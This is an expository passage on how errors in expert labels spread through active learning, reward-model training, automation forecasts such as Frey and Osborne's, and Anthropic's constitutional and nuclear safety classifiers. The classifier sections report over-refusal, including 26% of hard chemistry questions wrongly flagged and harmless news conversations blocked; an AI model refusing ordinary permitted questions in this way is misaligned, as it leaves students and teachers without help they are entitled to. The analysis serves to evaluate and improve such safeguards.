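The weights remove the bias only if every case has some chance of selection. Suppose 5% of all cases are in a dialect that the model gets wrong 40% of the time, but with such high confidence that the rule never selects them. The "other" group then shrinks to 85% of cases, and the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.85 × 2% = 4.7%, while the true error rate is 6.7%. The missing 2 points are the dialect's share of cases times its error rate, as Farquhar and colleagues' formula for the remaining bias predicts.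 Weighting can't recover them because none of the dialect cases have expert labels.

A simple remedy is to choose some of the cases at random. If 100 of the 1,000 labeled cases are chosen this way, about five will be in the dialect, and the model will get about two of those wrong. That is too few to measure the problem well but enough to reveal it. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tests a similar scheme that selects mostly texts a language model is likely to have mislabeled, plus 10% chosen uniformly at random.

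### When correcting the bias makes a model worse

An unrepresentative set of labels can also distort what a model learns. Suppose borderline answers deserve 50 points, all others deserve 80, and 10% of the pool is borderline. The pool's average is then 77, but a model that has to give every answer the same score will give 56 if 80% of its labels are on borderline answers. A model that can score the two groups separately will give them 50 and 80 with either mix of labels, because selection changes how often each kind of answer appears but not its correct score.

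Farquhar and colleagues similarly found that weighting the training cases improved a linear regression but made a neural network slightly less accurate on new images. The network had about 80,000 parameters and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. The weights reduced its accuracy even though they removed the bias from the estimate of its error.

Farquhar and colleagues explain this result by two biases that had been offsetting each other. A flexible network fits its training cases better than new ones, so its error on them is misleadingly low. Active selection favours hard cases, which raises that error. Removing the second bias leaves nothing to offset the first. The two biases offset each other well only when they are similar in size, and in a version of the experiment with pictures of clothing, the bias from overfitting was much larger. Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights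 to usually help when measuring a finished model, where overfitting is no longer a concern.

### Confident mistakes stay hidden

The problem in the dialect example affects training as well as measurement. Uncertainty sampling skips a case that the model scores at 0.02 even if that score is wrong, so the experts never get a chance to correct the model.

An early version of OpenAI's filter was highly confident that the text "black women." was hateful. Selecting cases with scores near 0.5 would miss this mistake. OpenAI's sampling of high scores might catch it, but would not catch the opposite mistake, a real threat that the filter scores near 0. Only random sampling could find such a threat, and hateful threats made up 0.017% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled. At that rate, a random batch of 2,000 prompts would have only about a 30% chance of containing at least one.

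The researchers had people search for such mistakes. To correct them, they built training examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling in either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket". After they added 69,000 synthetic examples, the filter's score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reward model's uncertainty from a group of small networks that all take as input the internal numbers of the same fixed language model. If those numbers do not distinguish a threat in slang from a joke, none of the small networks can, and they may all give the same wrong answer. Choosing cases for coverage is less prone to this problem, but it also needs a similarity measure that separates unfamiliar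 cases from the rest.

### Borderline cases get the least reliable labels

Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, pairs of annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of comments in contested topics and over 90% in clear-cut topics. If the disagreements were all random mistakes, 62.5% agreement would mean each annotator mislabels 25% of comments, and 90.5% agreement would mean each mislabels 5%.

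With those error rates and the mix of cases in the table above, 7% of labels would be wrong if the cases were chosen randomly, and 21% if they were chosen actively. At a 25% error rate, detecting a small difference between cases also takes about four times as many labels as it would if every label were correct.

Some of the disagreement between experts is probably not error. Gruber, Alber and colleagues note in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) that active learning often assumes each case has one true label. If psychiatrists are evenly divided over an answer about self-harm, the model's predicted probability for it will stay near 0.5 however many of them label it, and uncertainty sampling will keep choosing similar answers. Choosing cases where models disagree with each other avoids this, as it did with comment A.

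For reward models, researchers give opposite advice about close calls. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for seeking them out. Their rule gives each pair of answers a priority:

priority = uncertainty about the gap in scores − size of the estimated gap

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 ± 2 scores 2 − 3 = −1, which means the better answer is already clear. A pair with a gap of 0.2 ± 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the experts judge it first. Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. In their example, every pair has to be judged separately and one has a much smaller gap than the rest. With 99 pairs that have a gap of 1 and one that has a gap of 0.1, their rule needs on the order of 200 labels, while a rule that always picks the pair with the widest uncertainty needs on the order of 10,000.

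Melikidze and colleagues found that large gaps work better. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, used a rule to select two of the answers, and asked a large language model which was better. They then trained a chatbot and a reward model on these judgments. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| How the rule picks two answers | Gain for chatbot | Gain for reward model |
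|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With either of the last two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better chatbot than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on a full dataset built without active selection. Melikidze and colleagues think that choices between two strong answers are too noisy for a model to learn much from.

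Zhao and Jun want to find the right winner in every pair of a fixed set, and their proofs assume that a formula such as Bradley–Terry describes the judges' noise exactly. Melikidze and colleagues instead want high benchmark scores, and they collect one judgment per prompt, so they can't average out the noise in close calls. Training mostly on pairs with large gaps is risky if the reward model must rank good answers against each other, because its close calls will then depend largely on its prior.

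### Experts who see the model's suggestion

By the time a case reaches an expert, the model has already made a prediction about it. Showing the expert that prediction might save time, but it may also do harm.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's suggestions affect people's judgments, using 410 crowdworkers. In the main experiment, the workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the workers' choices overlapped with 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked. When other workers saw GPT-4's choices first, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The number of excerpts marked with the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 without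 suggestions to 19 with them.

GPT-4 also appeared much more accurate when it was scored against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers, although its answers were the same. Agreement between the model and people who have seen its answers is poor evidence that the model is right, though the unassisted labels aren't necessarily closer to the truth, since the task is subjective. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but they did not test this.

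If experts see the model's suggested labels, its errors can build up over rounds of active learning. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of borderline cases, and experts who would otherwise label them correctly accept half of its wrong suggestions. The model's measured error rate on those cases falls to 15%, although it is still wrong on 30% of them. The next round of training then includes labels that repeat the model's mistakes, the kind of error that did lasting damage in the experiments with wrong answer keys.

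Builders can avoid this by hiding the prediction until the expert has answered. That would not have slowed the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, who took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though some of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

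## Extending forecasts to cases no expert considered

Developers can test a safety filter by having experts label a random sample of cases and counting the filter's mistakes. A forecast for 2030 is harder to test, because new expert labels would also be forecasts. The best-known forecasts of this kind concern the future of jobs.

### From 70 labels to 47% of jobs

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how many American jobs computers could take over. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

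They then trained a classifier to predict the labels from nine O\*NET scores, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They used these scores to represent three kinds of work that they expected to be hard to automate: perceiving and handling objects, being creative, and dealing with people. They applied the classifier to 702 occupations and counted those with a probability above 0.7 as high risk. The high-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers.

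Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, since that also depends on wages, regulation and public acceptance. Other researchers soon reused the probabilities. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) lists applications to Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and a group of 40 developing countries, among others. Any error the labellers shared about accountants, for example, could therefore affect forecasts for countries on several continents.

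Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, the classifier scored the first higher about 89% of the time. They concluded that their judgments were consistently related to the O\*NET scores, and that a slightly different set of 70 occupations would have given similar results.

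This test measures how well the model reproduces the labellers' judgments, not whether those judgments are correct. If the labellers consistently overestimated what computers can do, the test would not reveal it. The test also covered only easy cases, because Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they were most confident about. The other 632 occupations presumably include most of the doubtful ones, and the test provides little evidence about how the model performs on those.

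Frey and Osborne argued that using only confident labels reduced the risk of subjective bias. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, objects that this merely selects the jobs on which everyone agrees. The objection is sound because, although confident labels probably contain less random error, a group of people can confidently make the same mistake.

Frey and Osborne also expected the classifier to correct mistaken labels by following the overall pattern. As the American Action Forum points out, they had labelled restaurant servers 0, but the model gave servers a 94% chance of automation. It gave 59% to managers of transport, storage and distribution, whom they had also labelled 0. The model's output doesn't show whether it corrected two mistakes or overruled two sound judgments because the nine scores left out something in the job descriptions.

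Coelli and Borland suspect that the labels are biased towards automation. The labellers marked 37 of the 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose tasks include interpreting records and interviewing staff. AI models have since become much better at interpreting records, but the labellers were asked about the equipment available in 2013. They also had to assume that the necessary data existed, although collecting information is part of many skilled jobs. Coelli and Borland add that specialists often overrate the effects of their own field, as surgeons have overrated their treatments. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the tendency among the labellers.

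Frey and Osborne argued that work requiring dexterity would be hard to automate. In the 70 labels, manual dexterity had no clear relationship with automation, but the model's predicted risk rose with dexterity across all the occupations. Coelli and Borland think this is because jobs that require dexterity tend to score low on attributes like originality and negotiation, and high scores on those attributes were associated with lower risk in the labels.

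### How a Gaussian process passes on errors

A Gaussian process, the type of model that Frey and Osborne used, forecasts a new case as a weighted sum of the labels on similar cases. In the basic version, the labels are numbers and the calculation is

forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …, with w = (K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here y₁ and y₂ are the labels, k lists how similar each labelled case is to the new one, and K is a table of how similar the labelled cases are to each other. The model assumes each label contains random error with variance σ², and the identity matrix I adds that variance only to the diagonal of K. A label gets more weight if its case resembles the new one, and less if its case resembles other labelled cases or the label is noisy.

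Suppose the possible scores have a variance of 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. Experts have labelled two occupations, each with a similarity of 0.8 to a third that nobody has labelled. The two have a similarity of 0.6 to each other. By symmetry they get the same weight:

w = 0.8 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.6) = 0.43

If both labels are too high by 1, the forecast is too high by 2 × 0.43, or 0.86. If the labels instead have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the errors partly cancel, and the forecast is typically off by √2 × 0.43, or 0.61.

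The next table adds a variation in which twelve experts label each occupation and another in which the new occupation is much less like the labelled ones. The last column gives the standard deviation that the model outputs for its forecast.

| Situation | Weight of each labelled occupation | Effect of a shared error of 1 | Typical effect of independent errors of 1 | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
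| One expert, similarity 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Twelve experts, similarity 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| One expert, similarity 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.98 |

Adding experts cuts the effect of independent errors by two thirds, but it slightly increases the effect of a shared error, because the model gives more weight to labels it treats as more reliable. The model's reported uncertainty also falls, but it depends only on the similarities and the assumed noise, so it would be the same if all 24 labels were wrong in the same direction.

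In the last row, the forecast stays close to the model's prior of zero, so the experts' labels have little effect on it, whether they are correct or share an error.

Frey and Osborne's labels were classes, so their model also had to convert scores into probabilities. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a score of 0.86 to about 70%. In this simplified example, an error of 1 shared by two labels would therefore be enough to move an occupation from 50% to about 70%, the edge of their high-risk group.

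### The Future of Skills study

Michael Osborne also worked with Bakhshi and two other researchers on the occupational forecast for 2030, which used a Gaussian process too. Their two panels labelled thirty occupations each. The panels had to consider seven trends, including ageing, globalisation and climate change as well as technology, so their question was broader than whether machines could do a job.

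The model then predicted whether each occupation's share of the workforce would grow.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with a forecast | 772 | 365 |
| Workers in occupations with over a 70% chance of a growing share | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Workers in occupations with under a 30% chance | 18.7% | 21.2% |

About seven in ten workers fall between these limits, compared with only 19% in Frey and Osborne's forecast. Bakhshi and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Their model took into account how certain the experts said they were. It also used 120 scores to describe each occupation instead of nine, which makes occupations less similar to one another. Lower similarity keeps forecasts closer to the prior, as in the last row of the Gaussian process example.

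The model used each expert's final answer after the panel's debate and treated these answers as independent estimates of the same underlying demand. If one persuasive expert had convinced eleven others that an occupation would shrink, the model would have counted twelve pieces of evidence. That is reasonable if the expert told the others something true that they did not know. But if the expert was wrong, the others would have adopted the mistake, and their agreement would have made the model more confident in it.

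Comparing the panel's answers before and after the debate would show how much they changed, but not whether they became more accurate.

Healthcare ranked lower in the American results than an ageing population would suggest. The forecast put all of the country's 4.9 million health practitioners in occupations with more than a 50% chance of a growing share, but only 4% of them in occupations with more than a 70% chance. Bakhshi and colleagues mention uncertainty about health policy as a possible reason, and note that too few of the thirty labelled occupations were from healthcare. The forecast may therefore reflect the experts' doubts or how few healthcare occupations they were asked about.

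To see how much the experts' judgment mattered, Bakhshi and colleagues replaced it with employment trends. They extrapolated past employment in each of the thirty occupations to 2030, drew twelve simulated answers per occupation from the extrapolations, and trained the model on those answers.

In the United States, the experts' labels led to more pessimistic forecasts than the trend-based labels for most groups of occupations. The probability of growth was 47 percentage points lower for financial clerks and 40 points lower for financial specialists, but 9 points higher for engineers. (The study's table describes the subtraction in the opposite order, but that would give financial clerks a negative probability under the trend-based labels.) British experts were also more pessimistic overall, though they were 23 points more optimistic about electrical and electronic trades.

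For financial clerks, changing the source of thirty labels changed the forecast by almost half of the possible range. The experts may have foreseen automation that past trends could not show, or they may have been too pessimistic, and we cannot tell which from this comparison. The comparison also understates how much the labels could vary, because the experts had seen plots of past employment before they answered.

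Bakhshi and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict some of a panel's labels from the rest. It scored about 0.95 for both countries, where 1 is perfect, and they took this as a sign that small changes to the set of occupations would not matter much. But all the labels in each test came from the same people, who had read the same material and heard the same debate, so the test does not show how well the model would predict another panel's labels.

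The researchers warn that the judgments of one group of experts "could be very different to another", and that a different panel might have led to different predictions. The two workshops do not test this, because each panel judged its own country's occupations. A direct test would give two separate panels the same thirty occupations, train a model on each panel's labels, and compare the forecasts for all the other occupations. A large difference would show that the choice of panel matters, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because two panels of similar people could make the same mistakes.

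The study's forecasts of occupations that do not exist were the furthest from its labels. The researchers started from 50 existing occupations and adjusted the 120 scores step by step to increase predicted demand until it stopped rising. They kept the results that were not too close to any existing job, which left four hypothetical occupations for the United States and two for Britain. One of the American ones combines customer service with physical strength, and the existing jobs most similar to it are animal caretakers, massage therapists and personal care aides.

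Bakhshi and colleagues write that demand for the four American occupations would almost certainly rise. But no expert had judged those occupations, and a search for the highest forecast will tend to find cases where the model overestimates demand as well as cases where demand is in fact high.

### A test with known answers

Researchers can study this kind of forecasting sooner by choosing a quantity that they know and their participants do not. In *Improving out-of-population prediction*, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 1,440 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace, to estimate the average high temperature in each month for three cities. One city was in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed.

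Half the participants had help from a model of American temperatures. They chose one of 18 large American cities and saw its temperature curve before making their own estimates for the target city. The researchers also applied judgmental bootstrapping to everyone's answers by fitting a smooth curve to each person's twelve estimates for a city and replacing the estimates with the curve.

The table shows the average errors in degrees Fahrenheit.

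| Target city | Error without help | Error with help | Reduction from help alone | Reduction from help and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.5 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Elsewhere in the northern hemisphere | 15.9 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Southern hemisphere | 17.9 | 15.9 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The American model helped most for American cities and least in the southern hemisphere. Bootstrapping added nothing for American cities but reduced the error in the southern hemisphere by a further 1.3 degrees, perhaps because people's guesses were more erratic there. A much simpler method, replacing each estimate with the average of those for the months before and after, worked about as well. This suggests that the benefit came from smoothing out random error rather than from the particular curve.

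Even with both methods, the average error for southern cities was over 14 degrees. Smoothing cannot correct the estimates of someone who thinks July is hot in Sydney, because the smoothed curve still puts summer in the wrong half of the year.

Knowledge of weather helped more with cities in the southern hemisphere than with American cities. For southern cities, the typical participant's estimates were about as inaccurate as the unadjusted temperatures of the American city they had chosen. The tenth of participants who scored highest on a weather quiz made estimates that were much more accurate than their chosen city's temperatures, presumably because more of them allowed for the reversed seasons. For American cities, adjusting the chosen city's temperatures made the estimates worse, even among this group.

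The experiment supports bootstrapping as a way to reduce random error in unfamiliar settings, but it does not test the larger step in the occupational forecasts, which extended judgments to occupations no expert had assessed. Each curve replaced a participant's estimates for a city that the participant had already considered. Nobody used the answers about Sydney and Lima to predict the temperature in a city that no participant had considered. The participants were also members of the public, and temperature follows a much more regular pattern than employment.

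### Whole occupations or separate tasks

Some economists object that computers take over tasks, and seldom whole occupations. Two people with the same job title may do different tasks, so one job may be easier to automate than the other. According to Coelli and Borland, Melanie Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their tasks to estimate how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and then predicted the risk for each worker. They concluded that 9% of American jobs were at high risk, compared with Frey and Osborne's estimate of 47%.

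The lower figure is not fully independent of the higher one. Arntz and colleagues trained their model on Frey and Osborne's output, which came from the 70 labels, so any bias in those labels could affect both figures.

Coelli and Borland also doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain most of the gap. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad groups, and averaging within broad groups moves probabilities towards the middle. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of workers in two occupations, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Half of these workers are above the 0.7 cut-off. But if the model cannot distinguish the two occupations and gives everyone the average, 0.6, the estimated share of jobs at high risk falls from 50% to zero, although the average risk has not changed.

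The choice of cut-off also matters. In the data Coelli and Borland used, 64% of workers were in occupations above a cut-off of 0.5, 48% were above 0.7, and 31% were above 0.9. They argue that any cut-off is arbitrary.

Frey and Osborne acknowledged part of the problem in their original paper, writing that their probabilities described the full automation of an occupation and did not cover cases where computers take over some tasks and free people to do others. This limits their claim but does not show that whole occupations are the right unit. The Future of Skills study addressed a different criticism, that automation forecasts ignore everything else that affects demand, but still gave each occupation a single forecast. Fortune (2023) reported that, ten years after the first paper, Frey and Osborne had returned to it with the opposite worry, that they might have underestimated the near-term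 effects of automation.

### The forecasts against employment data

Employment figures are an imperfect test of Frey and Osborne's forecast. A job that computers could do may survive because people are cheaper, and a job may disappear for reasons unrelated to technology. Still, if their probabilities contain useful information about automation, employment should grow more slowly on average in occupations with high probabilities.

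Coelli and Borland tested this with American data for 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7% in the high-risk occupations and 11% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities. Employment grew by 6.6 percentage points less in an occupation with a probability of 1 than in one with a probability of 0, though the probabilities accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

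When Coelli and Borland took account of an older classification, which divides jobs into routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive, this difference fell from 6.6 points to 2.7, which is too small to distinguish from zero in these data. Routine cognitive work, such as office administration and sales, grew by about 1%, while the other three categories grew by 11% to 12%. The forecast had therefore identified some of the jobs that grew slowly, but it added little to what economists could already predict. It was also badly wrong about some jobs, such as personal care aides, whose employment nearly doubled although the model had put them at high risk.

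*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares the forecast with employment from 2019 to 2024. On average, employment fell by 3% in high-risk occupations and by 6% in medium-risk ones, and both groups did worse than low-risk occupations. Some high-risk predictions look accurate, since the number of telemarketers fell by 51% and switchboard operators by 47%.

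The order of the high- and medium-risk groups means little. The averages appear to count every occupation equally, regardless of size, and the high-risk group includes fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without them, that group's average would show a fall of about 6%, the same as the medium-risk group's. The comparison also covers only 70 occupations, chosen for their very high or very low scores on a newer measure of exposure to AI, and the period includes the pandemic.

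Total employment shows little sign of mass job loss so far. Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, compares predictions of such loss with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of modest change, and finds that data for 2010 to 2023 strongly support the official projections. This is evidence against reading the 47% as a forecast of jobs lost by now, but it is weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne's claim, which was about what computers could do by some time between roughly 2023 and 2033.

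The date of the labels is another possible source of shared error. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected creative and social skills to protect jobs for a decade or two. Broady and colleagues argue that language models and better robots have since weakened all three barriers to automation in the 2013 paper, and that some occupations once considered fairly safe, such as programming, are now among the most exposed. Experts who all judged in the same year could easily have missed these changes. If the forecast overstated the risk for some jobs and understated it for others, the total might look reasonable even though many individual predictions were wrong.

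### Newer ratings of exposure to AI

More recent measures rate how useful AI is for the work in each occupation, not how likely the occupation is to disappear. Broady and colleagues use one that other researchers built from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. An occupation scores high if people successfully use Copilot for a large share of its activities. Writing, sales, customer service and programming score high, while operating machinery and physical care score low.

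High scores have not so far been associated with job losses. From 2019 to 2024, employment rose by 4% in the 38 occupations that Broady and colleagues matched from the top of the list, and fell by about 1% in the 35 they matched from the bottom. The scores could still be right, because a tool that makes workers more productive can increase demand for those workers, and most of the period came before these tools were widely used.

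Data up to 2026 are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, divided workers into five groups by another measure of exposure and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. *Highlights from the new revision of "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) also reports no widespread job losses from AI in payroll records, but it does report an employment gap for young workers in highly exposed occupations, which continued to widen through mid-2026. An average over workers of all ages could hide such a gap. Neither result tests the older forecasts directly, because both studies sort occupations by exposure to AI rather than by Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

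Language models can also rate exposure directly, by reading a description of each task in a job and applying written rules. A model can rate every task, so researchers don't need to extend a few dozen labels to hundreds of occupations. People can rate a sample of the same tasks to check the model's ratings.

High agreement in such a check can be misleading when most tasks get the same rating. Suppose people rate 20 of 100 tasks as exposed, and the language model also rates 20 as exposed, but only 10 tasks are in both groups. The ratings match on 80 tasks, 10 that both rated as exposed and 70 that neither did. A model that rated every task as not exposed would also match people's ratings on 80 tasks.

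Even perfect agreement between a language model and people would show only that the model reproduces their judgments. Both may judge a job from a short written description, as Frey and Osborne's labellers did, and miss the same parts of the work. Asking people who do the job to rate its tasks would help reveal such gaps, although these workers may be no better at predicting what AI will be able to do in ten years.

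## Turning experts' written rules into classifiers and graders

In the occupational forecasts, experts judged cases and a model learned the pattern behind their judgments. Some systems instead start with rules that experts write down. A language model then either uses the rules to produce labelled examples or applies them directly to each new case.

Having a language model apply experts' written rules produces labels with little expert time, and the rules don't change when an expert is tired. But the experts no longer judge the cases themselves, so every label depends on how they worded a rule and how the model interprets it. If the model misapplies a rule, thousands of labels can be wrong in the same direction.

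### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes for each heading in lists of forbidden and permitted content. For a version that screens conversations for help with chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues made the permitted list much longer than the forbidden one. Language models then translated and reworded the examples to produce more. The researchers trained one classifier to score users' questions and another to score the chatbot's answers, and chose a threshold for each.

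A vague rule is the first possible source of error. The permitted list includes "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons. A paragraph in a school history book clearly qualifies, but the rule leaves open how much detail a student writing a dissertation on the First World War may have. The forbidden list includes information on how to access chemical laboratories, while the permitted list includes access to a college laboratory. Two experts could accept both lists and still disagree about a request from a student who wants to use another university's lab.

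The language model settles such questions as it writes, and it may settle them differently from the experts. Suppose it writes 5,000 examples under forbidden headings, all labelled harmful, and 5,000 under permitted headings, all labelled harmless. If 250 of the first group and 100 of the second are questions about the history of chemical warfare, which the experts would allow, a classifier that learns these labels well will give such a question a 71% chance of being harmful. Writing ten times as many examples in the same proportions would not change that figure.

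Sharma and colleagues ran into problems of this kind. Their generator occasionally refused to answer, which would have left harmless text labeled as forbidden, so they used another language model to filter out the refusals. They also tried adding harder examples devised by a language model. The supposedly harmless ones were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the data noisier, and the researchers left them out of the chemical-weapons version.

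A classifier also inherits biases from the model it is trained from, as reward models do. The classifiers worked best when the researchers started from a model that had only been pretrained. Starting from a safety-trained model gave worse results, probably because the safety training conflicted with the written rules. For example, such a model might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, even though the rules covered only chemical weapons.

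Translating and rewording the examples helps a classifier recognise the same request in different words, and detection generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of variation. But each variation keeps the label of the original. If researchers turn one mislabelled history question into twenty versions, the classifier trains on the same error twenty times.

Variation doesn't add new subjects either, so a kind of case that nobody listed may be missing. To test how much the permitted list mattered, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the examples written from it, keeping only a general pool of harmless text. Including those examples improved attack detection by over 40%.

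Harmless training examples help a classifier catch harmful requests, probably because they allow a lower threshold for blocking. If ordinary chemistry questions score up to 0.8, the threshold has to be above 0.8 to let them through, and a harmful request that scores 0.7 gets through as well. Once training on permitted chemistry lowers the ordinary questions' scores to at most 0.3, the threshold can drop to 0.4, and the system blocks the request that scores 0.7.

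The researchers could also reduce false alarms by finding subjects the classifier wrongly blocked, adding them to the permitted list and retraining. Gaps in the forbidden list are harder to find this way, because users don't complain when the classifier lets a harmful request through.

Even with the longer list, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the advanced chemistry questions in GPQA, compared with 1.5% of the much easier ones in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA errors to the classifiers' limited understanding, and larger classifiers did generally make fewer such mistakes. A gap in the rules may also have contributed, since much of the permitted chemistry is everyday or school-level, such as cooking, cleaning products and common medicines.

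### Thresholds and refused traffic

A threshold can also be wrong because the builders chose it using traffic unlike what the system later handles. Sharma and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a test of whether chatbots refuse too much. They looked for thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits, such as 5% of the single questions in WildChat.

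An early prototype, which prioritized catching attacks, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The later chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is 19 conversations, a difference Sharma and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. A filter on top of a chatbot can only add refusals, so the true rise is presumably above zero, but the sample is too small to measure it well.

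Refusal rates also vary by subject, which the average doesn't show. In 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the chatbot refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The increase from the classifiers was about nine times the overall rise on Claude.ai, so a chemistry teacher would see many more refusals than a typical user.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. A very small classifier screens all traffic by reading the chatbot's internal activity, and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores. The two classifiers' errors were less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers, so averaging should cancel some of them, but not an error that both learned from the same misread rule.

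Over a month of real traffic from December 2025, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls that a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and an 87% drop from the original system, which is the difference between 0.38 and 0.05. But these are different measures:

- The 0.38% is a rise in refusals, compared with the same chatbot without classifiers, in a sample of conversations.
- The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the classifiers flagged, including any that deserved it.

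If each conversation contains five queries, a flag rate of 0.05% per query could mean that up to 0.25% of conversations contain a flagged query. The two systems also followed different rules and guarded different chatbots.

The 2026 paper includes a closer comparison, in which a system of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's rate is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed far more computing power to run.

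A threshold set on one kind of traffic can refuse a different share of requests on another. The researchers set the thresholds of the older design and the first intermediate design so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older design refused 0.073% and the intermediate design refused 0.038%. The lower rates were convenient for users, but stricter thresholds would have met the same 0.1% limit and might have caught more harmful requests. There is also no single conversion factor between the two kinds of traffic, since one rate fell by about a quarter and the other by more than half.

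Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve the classifiers. Contractors wrote the pool of harmless queries for the 2025 version, and their idea of an ordinary question may differ from what users ask.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). The classifier separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

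According to Anthropic, the agency's staff spent a year testing the company's models for nuclear risks and then supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic turned into a classifier. The agency could not share secrets and Anthropic could not share users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts that Anthropic generated from the agency's examples. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

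The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Together, these figures reveal the mix of prompts in the test. If a share s of the prompts were concerning, the only errors were the 5.2% of those that the classifier missed:

1 − 0.962 = 0.052 × s, so s = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning (between 71% and 75%, allowing for rounding). Of the 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and only about 80 were benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

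Eighty correct answers on 80 benign prompts rule out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction p of benign prompts, the chance of no false alarms in 80 is (1 − p)⁸⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3.7%.

A false-positive rate of 3.7% would matter in real use, where most conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 100 out of 10,000 such conversations were concerning, the classifier would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 366 others, so about four out of five flags would be false. Its overall accuracy would still be 96%, the same as in the test. If the false-positive rate were actually 0.1%, there would be only about 10 false flags, but a test with 80 benign prompts is too small to distinguish between the two rates.

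### Tests with the same blind spots as the rules

The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic ran it on real traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

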